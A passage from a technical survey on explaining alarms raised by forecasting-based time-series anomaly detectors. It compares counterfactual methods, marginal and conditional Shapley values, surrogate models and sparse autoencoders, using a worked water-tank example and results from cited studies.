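$$\min_{z'}\; \max\{0,\; s(z') - \tau\} + \lambda\, d(z, z') + \mu\, r(z')$$

The first term is positive while the alarm is on and zero otherwise. The distance $d$ keeps the copy close to the original, and $r$ penalises unrealistic series, such as jagged ones. If the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are too high, the search can stop with the alarm still on. For example, the search could start from the tank with its gauge at 16, change only the observed level, measure distance by the absolute change and omit the realism term. With $\lambda = 8$, it stops at a level of 14, where the squared error is 16, above the threshold of 9. With any $\lambda$ below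 6, it stops at 13, where the squared error is exactly 9.

The alarm would also not go off if the forecast rose from 10 to 13. This requires a current level of 13.75 instead of 10, or an inflow of 10 instead of 4. The table compares the three changes, assuming standard deviations of 1 for the level and 4 for the inflow.

| Change | Size | Size in standard deviations | Remaining jump from current to observed level |
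|---|---|---|---|
| Observed level from 16 to 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Current level from 10 to 13.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Inflow from 4 to 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |

Each column has its minimum in a different row. A search lowers the observed level if it minimises the total change, raises the inflow if it rescales the channels first, and raises the current level if it mainly penalises jumps. With Euclidean distance, the smallest change alters all three, giving a current level of 11.3, an inflow of 4.8 and an observed level of 14.4. The detector is the same in every case, so only $d$ and $r$ determine which of these answers is chosen.

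If only the window readings may change, the counterfactual with the smallest Euclidean distance adds 2.7 to the level and 1.7 to the inflow. These corrections are half those from likelihood compensation, which moves the forecast toward the observed value, because a counterfactual only has to bring the forecast within the threshold. If the inflow meter is again stuck at 4 while the real inflow is 16, a counterfactual inflow of 10 identifies the faulty channel but not the true inflow.

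### Ensembles of counterfactuals

Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, address this ambiguity by returning a set of counterfactuals instead of one. They alter only a short suspect part of the series, ten time steps long in their experiments, and hold the context before the anomaly fixed. Their method starts from the real series and lowers the anomaly score by gradient descent, with penalties for distance from the original and for jumps between neighbouring steps. It collects every version that scores below the threshold and keeps up to 100 of them, evenly spaced along the descent.

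A second variant can change the suspect part only by blurring it, which means averaging each reading with its neighbours in time. Sparse versions of both variants learn one weight per channel, so that most channels stay unchanged. For detectors without gradients, Sulem and colleagues train a separate probabilistic forecaster on the data, sample possible continuations of the context from it, and keep those that the detector labels as normal.

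In the tank example, the window would be the context and the observed level would be the suspect part. The descent would move the level through 13, 12 and 11 towards 10, and the set would show which observed levels are acceptable. It would not include the repair with a higher inflow, because the window can't change. The smoothness penalty also assumes that normal series are smoother than anomalous ones. A stuck sensor produces a series that is smoother than normal, so the penalty works against the repair.

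Sulem and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and two neural detectors, neither of them a forecaster. The two main gradient variants failed to find a counterfactual for 0% to 43% of the anomalies, depending on the detector and dataset. The sampling method's reported failure rate isn't comparable, because it is the share of continuations that the detector rejected. The sampled continuations scored as the most realistic on two of three measures, but both measure closeness to the forecaster that generated them. They were also much further from the real series. On Yahoo's web-traffic benchmark with one detector, their average distance was 6.06, compared with 1.54 for gradient descent without blurring.

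The spread within a set of counterfactuals is hard to interpret. On server data with one detector, the variance within a set was 1.21 for blurring and 4,639 for free changes. With the other detector, it was 23,339 for blurring and 0.52 for free changes. Sulem and colleagues suspected that the step size of the descent caused these differences, and in a small follow-up, larger steps did produce more diverse sets and more failures. A wide range of counterfactuals is therefore poor evidence that the detector tolerates a wide range of behaviour.

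To test root-cause accuracy, they also compared the channels changed by the sparse versions with those labelled anomalous. With one detector, 61% to 68% of the changed channels were labelled anomalous, but with the other only 20% to 22% were. The labels were the same for both detectors, so the low agreement may only mean that the second detector reacted to other channels.

### Fixing the channels in advance

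Counterfactuals found by gradient descent tend to change every channel a little, which makes them hard to read. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes only the channels with persistently high reconstruction errors. On data from a truck with 11 sensors, this cut the share of altered channels from 99% to 17%, and the detector classified 99% of the counterfactuals as normal. On a pump test rig, it classified only 67% as normal, compared with 72% when every channel could change.

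In one truck example, signal 7 had gone flat, although it normally follows signal 8 with a correlation of 0.99. For anomalies of this type, the counterfactuals restored a correlation of 0.93, and the researchers concluded that the sensor for signal 7 had broken. That diagnosis is sensible, but it depends heavily on the selection step, which prevented the method from changing signal 8 to match the flat signal. That change might also have stopped the detector from flagging an anomaly.

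### Replacing whole intervals

Trifunov, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution of Multivariate Time Series using Counterfactual Reasoning*, replace a channel's values throughout an anomaly and run the detector again. Their detector looks for the interval whose distribution differs most from the rest of the series. The explanation then takes four steps:

1. Choose a subset of at most half the channels (rounded up).
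2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the data outside the interval, covering relations both between channels and across time.
3. Draw new values for the chosen channels from this distribution, given the other channels inside the interval and the readings just before and after it.
4. Score the interval again, and compare the result with those for all other subsets of the same size.

Mishra and colleagues do something similar, using recorded values from comparable normal windows as replacements. Neither procedure requires the score to fall below a threshold, so each finds the replacement that lowers the score most, which may not lower it enough to prevent the alarm.

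Trifunov and colleagues judged the results by what climate scientists know about each event. For the European heatwave of 2003 at a German site, the original score was 142.6. Replacing the vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how dry the air is, lowered it to 51.2, and replacing precipitation as well lowered it to 30.1. The importance of both channels agrees with earlier research. Replacing air temperature alone lowered the score only to 141.0, which seems odd for a heatwave. A likely reason is that the new temperatures had to fit the other channels, and very dry air implies heat.

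The hurricane results are less clear. In buoy data, the paper attributes the event to wave height and wind speed, but wave height and air pressure scored better (129.7 against 182.6). In a test on gridded weather data, replacing wind speed alone raised the score from 610,000 to 38 million, so the replacement created a far larger anomaly than the one it was meant to explain.

### PUPAE compares only with normal data

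All of these methods run the detector on altered series. PUPAE, by Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *PUPAE*, never does. The researchers noticed that engineers, doctors and scientists often describe an anomaly as being like some normal pattern except for a particular corruption, and their method fills in this template. Given an anomalous stretch $A$, it finds the most similar stretch of normal data $T$, applies a set of operators $f$ to $A$, and chooses the one that most reduces the distance to $T$:

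$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{\lVert f(A) - T \rVert}{\lVert A - T \rVert}$$

PUPAE has eight operators, which stretch or shrink the series in time, ignore a short section, realign peaks, smooth the series, reverse it, turn it upside down, remove a linear trend, or rescale two parts separately. Ignoring and realigning carry extra penalties because they could otherwise bring almost any two series closer. The output is a sentence, for example that a day's electricity demand would be like that of 23 January 2013 if not for a spike at 4:30 am. PUPAE allows only one corruption per anomaly.

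To test PUPAE, Der and colleagues inserted eight kinds of corruption into 9,600 normal series. A separate detector found 7,831 of them, and PUPAE identified the right corruption in 84.4% of these. Accuracy was above 96% for five kinds, but 63% for spikes, 57% for steps and 44% for warped timing, which PUPAE often misclassified as uniform stretching.

This test measures whether the explanation correctly describes what happened to the data. It can't measure faithfulness, because PUPAE gives the same sentence whichever detector raised the alarm. In the experiments, a correct description of the data is close to a faithful explanation, because the detector, like PUPAE, relies on the distance between a stretch and the nearest normal one. A forecaster doesn't use this distance. If it raises a false alarm because it relies on outdoor temperature, PUPAE can describe how the flagged stretch differs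 from normal data but not why the forecast was wrong.

### Counterfactuals for forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Counterfactual work on forecasters has mostly explained forecasts, not alarms. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) defined the problem as changing the input until the forecast follows a desired course, and *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) still lists forecasting and anomaly detection as separate areas. Combining them is simple in principle. The detector raises no alarm if the forecast is within $\sqrt{\tau}$ of the observed value, so for the tank's reading of 16, the input must be changed until the forecast falls between 13 and 19. This may not be possible, however. The forecaster that has learned the overflow limit never predicts more than 12, so no change to the input window can prevent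 the alarm.

*ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate search for each window with a second neural network, trained once to propose changes for any window and target range. One part of the network selects the time steps to change, and another sets the size of each change. Across four forecasters and four datasets, an average of 91% of the forecast steps landed in the target range, compared with about 61% for the 2023 method, but its changes were larger than that method's. Each proposal took 0.007 seconds instead of 32 to 108. The targets were flat or rising trends in single series, and the method has no explicit realism term.

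The design of the second network largely determined which time steps appeared in the explanation, which matters for faithfulness. With the current forecast as an input, that network left 45% of the time steps unchanged and put 97% of the forecast steps in range. When the researchers removed that input, it left only 20% unchanged and put 99.9% in range, even though the forecaster and the targets were the same.

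Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026), in *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, explain the alarms of a forecasting detector. They set one channel's past readings to its median in the training data, recompute the anomaly score, and rank channels by how far the score falls. With the ranking cut off at the number of labelled channels, this recovered 60% and 57% of the labelled channels on two server datasets, compared with 57% and 54% for ranking channels by their own standardised errors. The gain in root-cause accuracy is small. Khosravinia and colleagues say that the scores describe the detector and are not guaranteed to match physical interventions.

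This method leaves the observed value unchanged, so it can't correct a fault in the newest reading. In the tank example, with the gauge at 16 and the medians equal to the earlier baselines, resetting either the level or the inflow raises the error, so the method would select neither.

### A true statement about one point

A valid counterfactual is faithful in a narrow sense, in that the detector does not flag that particular series. Anyone can check this by running the detector once, whereas an attribution cannot be checked as directly. It is less certain that no smaller change would have worked, because gradient descent on a neural network may miss one.

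The statement can also be true but reveal almost nothing about the forecaster. Lowering the observed level to 13 silences the alarm for any forecaster that predicts 10, whether it uses the level and inflow, relies on outdoor temperature or always outputs 10. Raising the inflow to 10 reveals more, but only about the forecast for that one altered window. Readings that the counterfactual doesn't change may matter just as much, as the current level does here.

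A valid counterfactual does not show that anything was wrong in the plant. In the test-rig data of Srinivasan and colleagues, 1,573 of the 4,361 explained alarms were false. The method found a valid counterfactual for 68% of the false alarms and 68% of the real ones.

An altered series may change the detector's output even if it could never occur. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactuals for classifiers, notes that changing one time point may require matching changes at others. Adding a realism term to the objective can enforce this, but the explanation then partly reflects that term as well as the model.

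In *AR-Pro*, Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024) offer a rare measurement of how often repairs modelled on normal data pass the detector. They trained a diffusion model, which generates realistic samples by removing noise step by step, on normal data from three industrial testbeds, then used it to fill in the readings that the detector had marked as anomalous. On average, only 2.7% of these repairs passed as normal, but 95.3% passed when each step also moved the sample towards a lower anomaly score. Either the diffusion model had not learned normal behaviour well, or the detector flagged normal behaviour as anomalous. The higher pass rate doesn't show which, because lowering the score can also produce an unrealistic series that the detector misses.

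## Correlated time steps and unrealistic inputs

In normal operation, sensor readings are largely redundant. A tank's level barely changes from one second to the next, and when a pump runs, flow and pressure rise together. This redundancy makes forecasting easier, but it also makes it unclear which readings a forecaster has learned to use.

Suppose the tank forecaster also receives the previous level, and the level barely changes in normal running. The original formula gives the current level a weight of 0.8 and the previous level a weight of 0. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, or of 2 and −1.2, also add up to 0.8, so they produce the same forecasts whenever the two levels are equal. It is therefore impossible to tell from such training data which pair is right. If the level then jumps from 10 to 16 with the inflow still at 4, the three versions forecast 14.8, 12.4 and 22.

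*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about models of any kind. If an expression such as "current level minus previous level" equals zero for every real input, adding it to the model's formula doesn't change any output on real data. The inputs that obey all such constraints form the data manifold. An explanation method that queries the forecaster only on the manifold can't distinguish the three versions of the tank forecaster. A method that also queries it off the manifold can, but its explanations depend on how the forecaster responds to off-distribution inputs, and training did little to control those responses.

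### Three small models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, published in July 2026, turns this problem into a test. Its models forecast from a window of two readings, the older $x_1$ and the newer $x_2$:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2 \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1 \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The model $f_1$ uses only the latest value, $x_2$, while $f_2$ uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The data for these two models follow $x_2 = \delta x_1$ plus noise, so the older value helps to predict the newer one. The data for $f_3$ have no noise, so $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ exactly. The bracket in $f_3$ is therefore zero on all the data, and $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$.

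The paper's criterion for judging explanations is DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows that never form a loop. The model's graph has an arrow from a reading to a forecast if the reading still carries information about the forecast when all the other readings are known. The explanation's graph has an arrow from every reading that scores above a threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if the two graphs imply the same independencies.

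The paper reduces this to two conditions. On-manifold evaluation requires that two models with the same outputs on all the data get the same attributions. Conditional separation requires that a reading score zero if it adds no information about the forecast beyond what the other readings provide. Under these conditions, the older reading should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and more than zero for $f_2$. The table gives its score under eight methods, including ShapTime (another Shapley method for sequences) and TS-MULE (an adaptation of LIME for time series).

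| Method | $f_1$ (correct: 0) | $f_2$ (correct: above 0) | $f_3$ (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency map | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

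Six of the eight fail only on $f_3$, while ShapTime and TS-MULE fail on both $f_1$ and $f_3$. FIT and WinIT miss the older reading in $f_2$ but pass on $f_1$ and $f_3$. Dynamask passes all three tests, but only because the paper counts its score of 0.01 under $f_2$ as a detection, while it counts the same score as an error for TS-MULE under $f_1$.

The verdict on $f_3$ is disputable because the saliency map's score of 0.25 equals the size of the slope in the formula. The score is wrong only if an explanation should ignore how the formula behaves outside the data.

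The criterion also has a problem when the newer reading $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ exactly. Each reading then determines the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. Conditional separation therefore requires zero for both readings, which leaves the explanation blank even though the forecast depends on both. The paper nevertheless draws an arrow from the newer reading. Real sensors are never perfectly redundant, but the closer they are to it, the more the model's graph depends on tiny differences between their readings.

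### What the analysis proves

The paper contains two short proofs. One concerns a score that measures how far the expected forecast moves when one learns a single reading:

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\big|$$

Under $f_1$, this score equals $|\beta\delta|$ times the mean absolute deviation of $x_1$, which is positive even though the model never uses $x_1$. Under $f_2$, the factor is $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$. The two scores are equal if $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, and then no threshold can separate the models. The other proof uses $f_3$, whose slope with respect to $x_1$ is $-\gamma\delta$, while that of $f_1$ is zero. A plain gradient therefore differs between $f_1$ and $f_3$, although they agree on all the data.

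The paper extends the first proof to SHAP, LIME, TimeSHAP and ShapTime, on the grounds that their scores are always at least some positive multiple of $\Phi$. Its results contradict this for KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, which both gave the older reading a score of 0.00 under $f_1$. A proof sketch that SHAP is not DAG-faithful has the same flaw. It uses a model like $f_1$ and is presented as covering both marginal and conditional replacement, but marginal replacement gives a score of exactly zero to a reading the model never uses.

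The evidence that the named methods fail therefore comes mostly from the table. One counterexample proves that a method isn't always right, if one accepts the criterion. But three linear models can't show how often trained forecasters contain terms like the one in $f_3$. The July 2026 analysis also offers no method that satisfies both conditions, and calls finding one the central open problem.

### When the vanishing term sets off the alarm

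Ignoring the extra term in $f_3$ can be a serious mistake in anomaly detection. Let $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ all be 1, so that consecutive values are equal in normal data. Then $f_1$ forecasts $x_2$, and $f_3$ forecasts $x_2 + (x_2 - x_1)$, which repeats the latest change. Both forecast 5 on the normal window (5, 5). On the abnormal window (1, 3), $f_1$ forecasts 3 and $f_3$ forecasts 5.

If the next reading is 3, $f_1$ has no error, while $f_3$ has a squared error of 4 and raises an alarm at any threshold below 4. If the next reading is 5, the errors are reversed. The term that made no difference on any normal window now determines whether the alarm sounds. An explanation restricted to normal data would have to treat $f_1$ and $f_3$ alike, so an engineer would wrongly conclude that $f_3$ ignores the older reading.

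The next table gives attributions of the forecast on the window (1, 3), first for the older reading and then for the newer one. The average normal reading is 2.

| Method | $f_1$, forecast 3 | $f_3$, forecast 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Shapley values, marginal replacement | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Shapley values, conditional replacement | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 2.5 |

Conditional replacement does register the extra term here. It fills in a missing reading by copying the other, so the expected forecast under $f_3$ is 1 given only the older reading and 3 given only the newer one. But the full coalition is the real window, which is itself abnormal, and $f_3$ gives 5 for it. Two models that agree on the data are therefore guaranteed to have the same conditional Shapley values only if the explained window also belongs to the data. Conditional Shapley values have a different fault in this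 example, since they give −0.5 to the older reading under $f_1$, which never uses it.

DAG-faithfulness can account for the abnormal window if the reference data include it. The paper suggests using the data that a model receives in deployment, which for a detector includes faults. Once the data include (1, 3), $f_1$ and $f_3$ no longer agree on every window, and $f_3$ gains an arrow from the older reading. But recorded faults are scarce, and a new fault may break the correlations in a way that no recorded fault did.

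### The case for explanations true to the model

The wider dispute takes its name from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Attributions that are true to the model describe how its output depends on its inputs, even if measuring this requires unrealistic inputs. Those that are true to the data also account for how the inputs vary together, even if that gives credit to an input the model never reads. For Shapley values, marginal replacement gives the first kind of attribution and conditional replacement gives the second.

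The original theory behind SHAP called for conditional replacement, and the software used marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is the correct choice. They distinguish quantities in the world from the program's inputs. In a plant, the level and the inflow affect each other. In the program, each input is a separate cause of the output, and a user can change one without changing the others. Changing one input gives no information about the others, so they should keep their ordinary joint distribution, as they do under marginal replacement. The argument requires no knowledge of causes in the plant.

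In their simplest example, a model takes two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and returns the first. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Marginal replacement attributes the whole ½ to the first input, while conditional replacement attributes ¼ to each, because the first can be inferred from the second.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) examined a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten inputs, and found that conditional replacement gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They also identified a problem with continuous measurements. If no other record has exactly the same value, conditioning on that value leaves only the record being explained, so every input gets an equal share. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten attributions became identical. A sensor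 that reports several decimal places would cause the same problem. Treating similar values as equal avoids it, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Chen and colleagues tested the two approaches on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. In a linear model, the marginal value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output changes when the feature is reset. The test therefore favoured the marginal ranking. Janzing and colleagues' numerical experiments have the same bias, because they use this formula as the correct answer.

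### The case for explanations true to the data

Frye and colleagues object that marginal replacement evaluates a model on inputs unlike its training data, where it may behave erratically. They call this problem "garbage-in-garbage-out". Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how it distorts a related measure, which shuffles one input across all records and calculates how much the predictions worsen. They simulated 2,000 records with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, the measure ranked these two above three uncorrelated inputs with the same true coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient 20% larger. The rankings were correct for linear models.

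They traced the cause in a smaller example, where the outcome depended only on $x_1$ but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with it. Where there was data, the forest mostly ignored $x_2$. In the regions without data, where one input is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from whichever part of the data its splits happened to reach, so the predictions did change with $x_2$. Shuffling moved many records into these regions. The resulting importance of $x_2$ reveals little about the real relationship, but it does reflect how the forest responds to $x_2$ there. This response matters for a detector because a fault can move a plant into such a region.

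Marginal Shapley values can also miss a model's indirect dependence on a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for any change in output when only the person's sex changed. The new model made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, yet its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. Conditional values were similar for both models because other inputs still revealed a person's sex. Similarly, a forecaster that doesn't read outdoor temperature may still depend on it through a heater's power draw. Its marginal attribution for temperature would be zero, which correctly reflects the inputs it reads but may mislead an engineer who wants to know whether cold weather will cause false alarms.

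Frye and colleagues' experiment most relevant to alarms used artificial records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value. An isolation forest, a detector made of randomly grown decision trees, identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the five altered features received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal replacement gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

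These error rates measure root-cause accuracy, because the researchers defined the correct answer by how they altered the data, not by what the forest computed. The experiment also shows why unrealistic inputs are especially troublesome for detectors. A detector's score is meant to rise when correlations break, and marginal replacement breaks them in almost every query. Even without the five altered features, mixing values from different records often produced an input that the forest classified as an outlier, so the calculation was comparing a real anomaly with artificial ones.

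### Realistic replacements are hard to produce

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples of impossible records that shuffling creates, such as retired children, and proposes restricted shuffles that stay closer to the data. Conditional replacement is also meant to stay close to the data, but it needs a good model of how the inputs depend on one another. When Zhao and colleagues estimated deleted readings from the remaining ones, the estimates for one of their three datasets were less accurate than training averages in 22 of 72 tests.

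Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, measured the effect on Shapley values using artificial series for which they could compute both the marginal and the conditional values. They explained classifiers, treated stretches of time as the players, and measured error as one minus the correlation with the correct values. On one dataset, filling removed stretches with zeros gave an error of 0.00 against the marginal values and 0.25 against the conditional ones. A study that scores explanations only against the conditional values would therefore penalise an exact marginal explanation.

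A learned conditional model had errors of 0.10 to 0.16 on the three datasets without a repeating cycle, but 0.76 and 0.87 on the two with one. In a repeating series, every stretch of time carries much the same information, so the correct values are nearly equal and cannot be meaningfully ranked. When Papillon and colleagues used parts of the body as players instead of stretches of time, the error of 0.87 fell to 0.22. In a plant where pumps cycle regularly, it may likewise be easier to determine which channel mattered than when.

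### Debugging a detector and diagnosing a plant

Chen and colleagues conclude in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging a detector needs to know which inputs change its output. The paper recommends marginal values for this purpose because they can show whether a model uses weight or body mass index when the two are strongly correlated. If two gauges measured the same tank, marginal values would show which one the forecaster depends on, and therefore which one could disrupt the forecasts if it failed. Conditional values would divide the credit between the gauges.

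However, marginal replacement breaks correlations at random rather than in the particular way a real fault does. A forecaster may respond strongly to a mixture of readings that no fault would produce. Debugging an alarm therefore requires unrealistic inputs that resemble the fault, such as the window (1, 3). An attribution averaged over arbitrary mixtures may not describe how the forecaster responds to those inputs.

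Someone diagnosing a plant cares less about the particular forecaster, and dividing credit among related channels can help them. To illustrate this with a search for genes that affect drug response, Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values still gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal values did similarly well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours.

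A shortlist of related channels still doesn't show which one failed first. Takeishi and Kawahara say that rigorous localisation of an anomaly requires a causal model of the system. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds causal knowledge into the attribution and splits each input's total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. In the tank, an earlier inflow could affect the forecast directly or by raising the current level. A correct split depends on an accurate causal diagram, which engineers may be able to draw for a tank but perhaps not for a plant with 51 channels.

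Another way to reduce the conflict is to change how the model is trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on text with masked words, so that missing words are familiar to it when they later remove words to explain an output. Training a forecaster on randomly masked readings could offer the same benefit, but this does not help with a detector that is already running.

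## Explanations produced by a second model

If a detector already in use is hard to explain directly, engineers can train a second model that is easier to explain, or have a language model write the explanation. In both cases the explanation comes from a model that did not raise the alarm, so it can be wrong about the detector even when the second model works well.

### A surrogate for an ensemble

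A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate another and explained in its place. LIME fits a small one around each window. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, trained a single surrogate for a whole forecasting system, AutoGluon. AutoGluon can combine statistical models, neural networks and foundation models such as Chronos, and no one explanation method suits all of these. Shuffling the inputs of the complete ensemble had given unstable results. For daily sales in 70 departments of Walmart stores, Zhao and Ma therefore took these steps:

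1. Train the ensemble and collect its forecasts.
2. Express each forecast in standard deviations from the average past sales of its series.
3. Compute a new set of readable inputs, such as the day of the week, rolling averages, the trend and a few past values.
4. Train LightGBM, a model made of boosted decision trees, to predict the ensemble's forecasts from these inputs.
5. Explain LightGBM with TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for decision trees.

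Without step 2, the Shapley values would measure every forecast relative to the average over all departments, so a small department would get large negative attributions merely because it is small.

Step 3 causes a mismatch between the explanation and the ensemble because the surrogate has different inputs. Zhao and Ma left out most past values to keep the explanation from becoming diluted. If the ensemble relied on sales from eleven days earlier, and the surrogate didn't have that value, the explanation would have to attribute the effect to another input, perhaps a rolling average.

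Zhao and Ma compared the two models' forecasts on 28 days of test data and found them close. This shows that the outputs agree, but the reasons may still differ. Suppose again that the tank forecaster relies on outdoor temperature, this time instead of the level, and that the temperature was always twice the level during training:

$$\text{next level} = 0.4 \times \text{temperature} + 0.5 \times \text{inflow}$$

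A surrogate that receives only the level and the inflow can learn the original formula, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and reproduce every forecast in normal operation. Its explanations attribute the forecasts partly to the level, which the forecaster does not use. On a day with a temperature of 0, a level of 10 and an inflow of 4, the forecaster predicts 2 and the surrogate predicts 10. If the gauge reads 10, the detector raises a false alarm with a squared error of 64, while the surrogate has no error to explain.

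Surrogates are therefore likely to be least reliable during alarms, when the usual relations between channels break down. Zhao and Ma saw a milder form of this when their surrogate matched the ensemble less closely on series that were harder to predict.

A surrogate can also agree closely with the forecaster on average and still miss the part of its behavior that matters. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much of a neural network's output a linear surrogate could reproduce. Some surrogates with high agreement failed to recover the network's advantage over simpler models, and several predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The same problem affects anomaly scores, which are made up of the forecaster's errors. If a forecaster's predictions have a standard deviation of 10, a surrogate that accounts for 99% of their variance misses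 them by about 1. If the forecaster normally misses the real readings by about 1, the surrogate's errors are as large as the errors that make up the score.

### Measuring whether the reasons agree

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely models agree in their reasons, using eleven language models that answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. They recorded each model's confidence in "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the confidence changed. For each pair of models, they computed the squared correlation between the two models' confidences (prediction fidelity) and between the changes in confidence (attribution fidelity). Median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and median attribution fidelity was 0.45, and attribution fidelity was lower for every pair.

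Much of the agreement in outputs came from both models getting the answer right. For one pair, the squared correlation between their confidences was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups formed by splitting the questions by correct answer. Two forecasters may likewise agree mainly because both follow the daily cycle. Chlenski and colleagues also compared the models' attention weights, which control how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The weights were very similar across the open models (median squared correlation 0.90) but barely predicted the effect of deleting a sentence.

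These were language models that nobody had trained to imitate one another, so a surrogate trained to imitate the forecaster may do better. One could easily adapt the test to forecasting by altering the same readings in the inputs of the forecaster and the surrogate and comparing how far each forecast moves. One would have to recompute engineered inputs, like Zhao and Ma's, from the altered readings.

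### Rescaling the surrogate's attributions

The surrogate's attributions add up to its own forecast, which rarely equals the ensemble's exactly. Zhao and Ma offer an optional correction. If $\phi_j$ are the surrogate's attributions, $\phi_0$ is the surrogate's average output and $\hat{y}$ is the ensemble's forecast, the corrected attributions are

$$\phi'_j = \phi_j \cdot \frac{\hat{y} - \phi_0}{\sum_k \phi_k}$$

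Suppose the surrogate attributes 3 to one input and 1 to another, so its forecast is 4 above the average, while the ensemble's forecast is 6 above it. Multiplying the attributions by 6/4 = 1.5 gives 4.5 and 1.5. They now add up to 6 as required, but their proportions are still the surrogate's, 3 to 1. If the inputs actually contributed 1 and 5 to the ensemble's forecast, the correction increases the total error from 2 + 4 = 6 to 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.

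The factor can also be negative. On the cold day in the tank, with baselines of 5 for the level, 2 for the inflow and 10 for the temperature, the surrogate attributes 4 to the level and 1 to the inflow. The real forecast of 2 is 3 below the baseline forecast of 5, so the factor is −3/5 and the attributions become −2.4 and −0.6. The temperature actually contributed −4 and the inflow +1, but an operator would conclude from the rescaled attributions that a high level and a high inflow had lowered the forecast. When the surrogate's attributions nearly cancel, the factor becomes very large. For example, if the attributions are 3 and −2.9 and the real forecast is 2 above the baseline forecast, they become 60 and −58.

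Zhao and Ma acknowledge that this step "lacks any theoretical support". They recommend a warning when the surrogate's attributions add up to zero and the ensemble's forecast differs from the average, because the formula then divides by zero. A warning would be just as useful whenever the two forecasts are far apart, because rescaling hides the mismatch between 4 and 6 that would otherwise lead a reader to distrust the explanation. Their main evidence that the attributions are right comes from a feature-injection test, discussed in the next section, in which the attributions had a correlation of 0.961 with an artificial price effect.

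### TimeSAE: rebuilding the window from components

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, keep the original forecaster and learn a simpler description of its input. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active components out of a large set. An encoder turns the window $x$ into a long list of component strengths and sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder builds a new window $\tilde{x}$ from the components that remain, and the original forecaster $f$ runs on this new window. The core of the training objective is

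$$\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 + \eta \cdot (\text{number of active components}) + \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2$$

The last term, called label fidelity, keeps the forecast for the rebuilt window close to the real one. Two further terms train the encoder to recognise new combinations of components and encourage the same change to a component to affect the output similarly in different windows.

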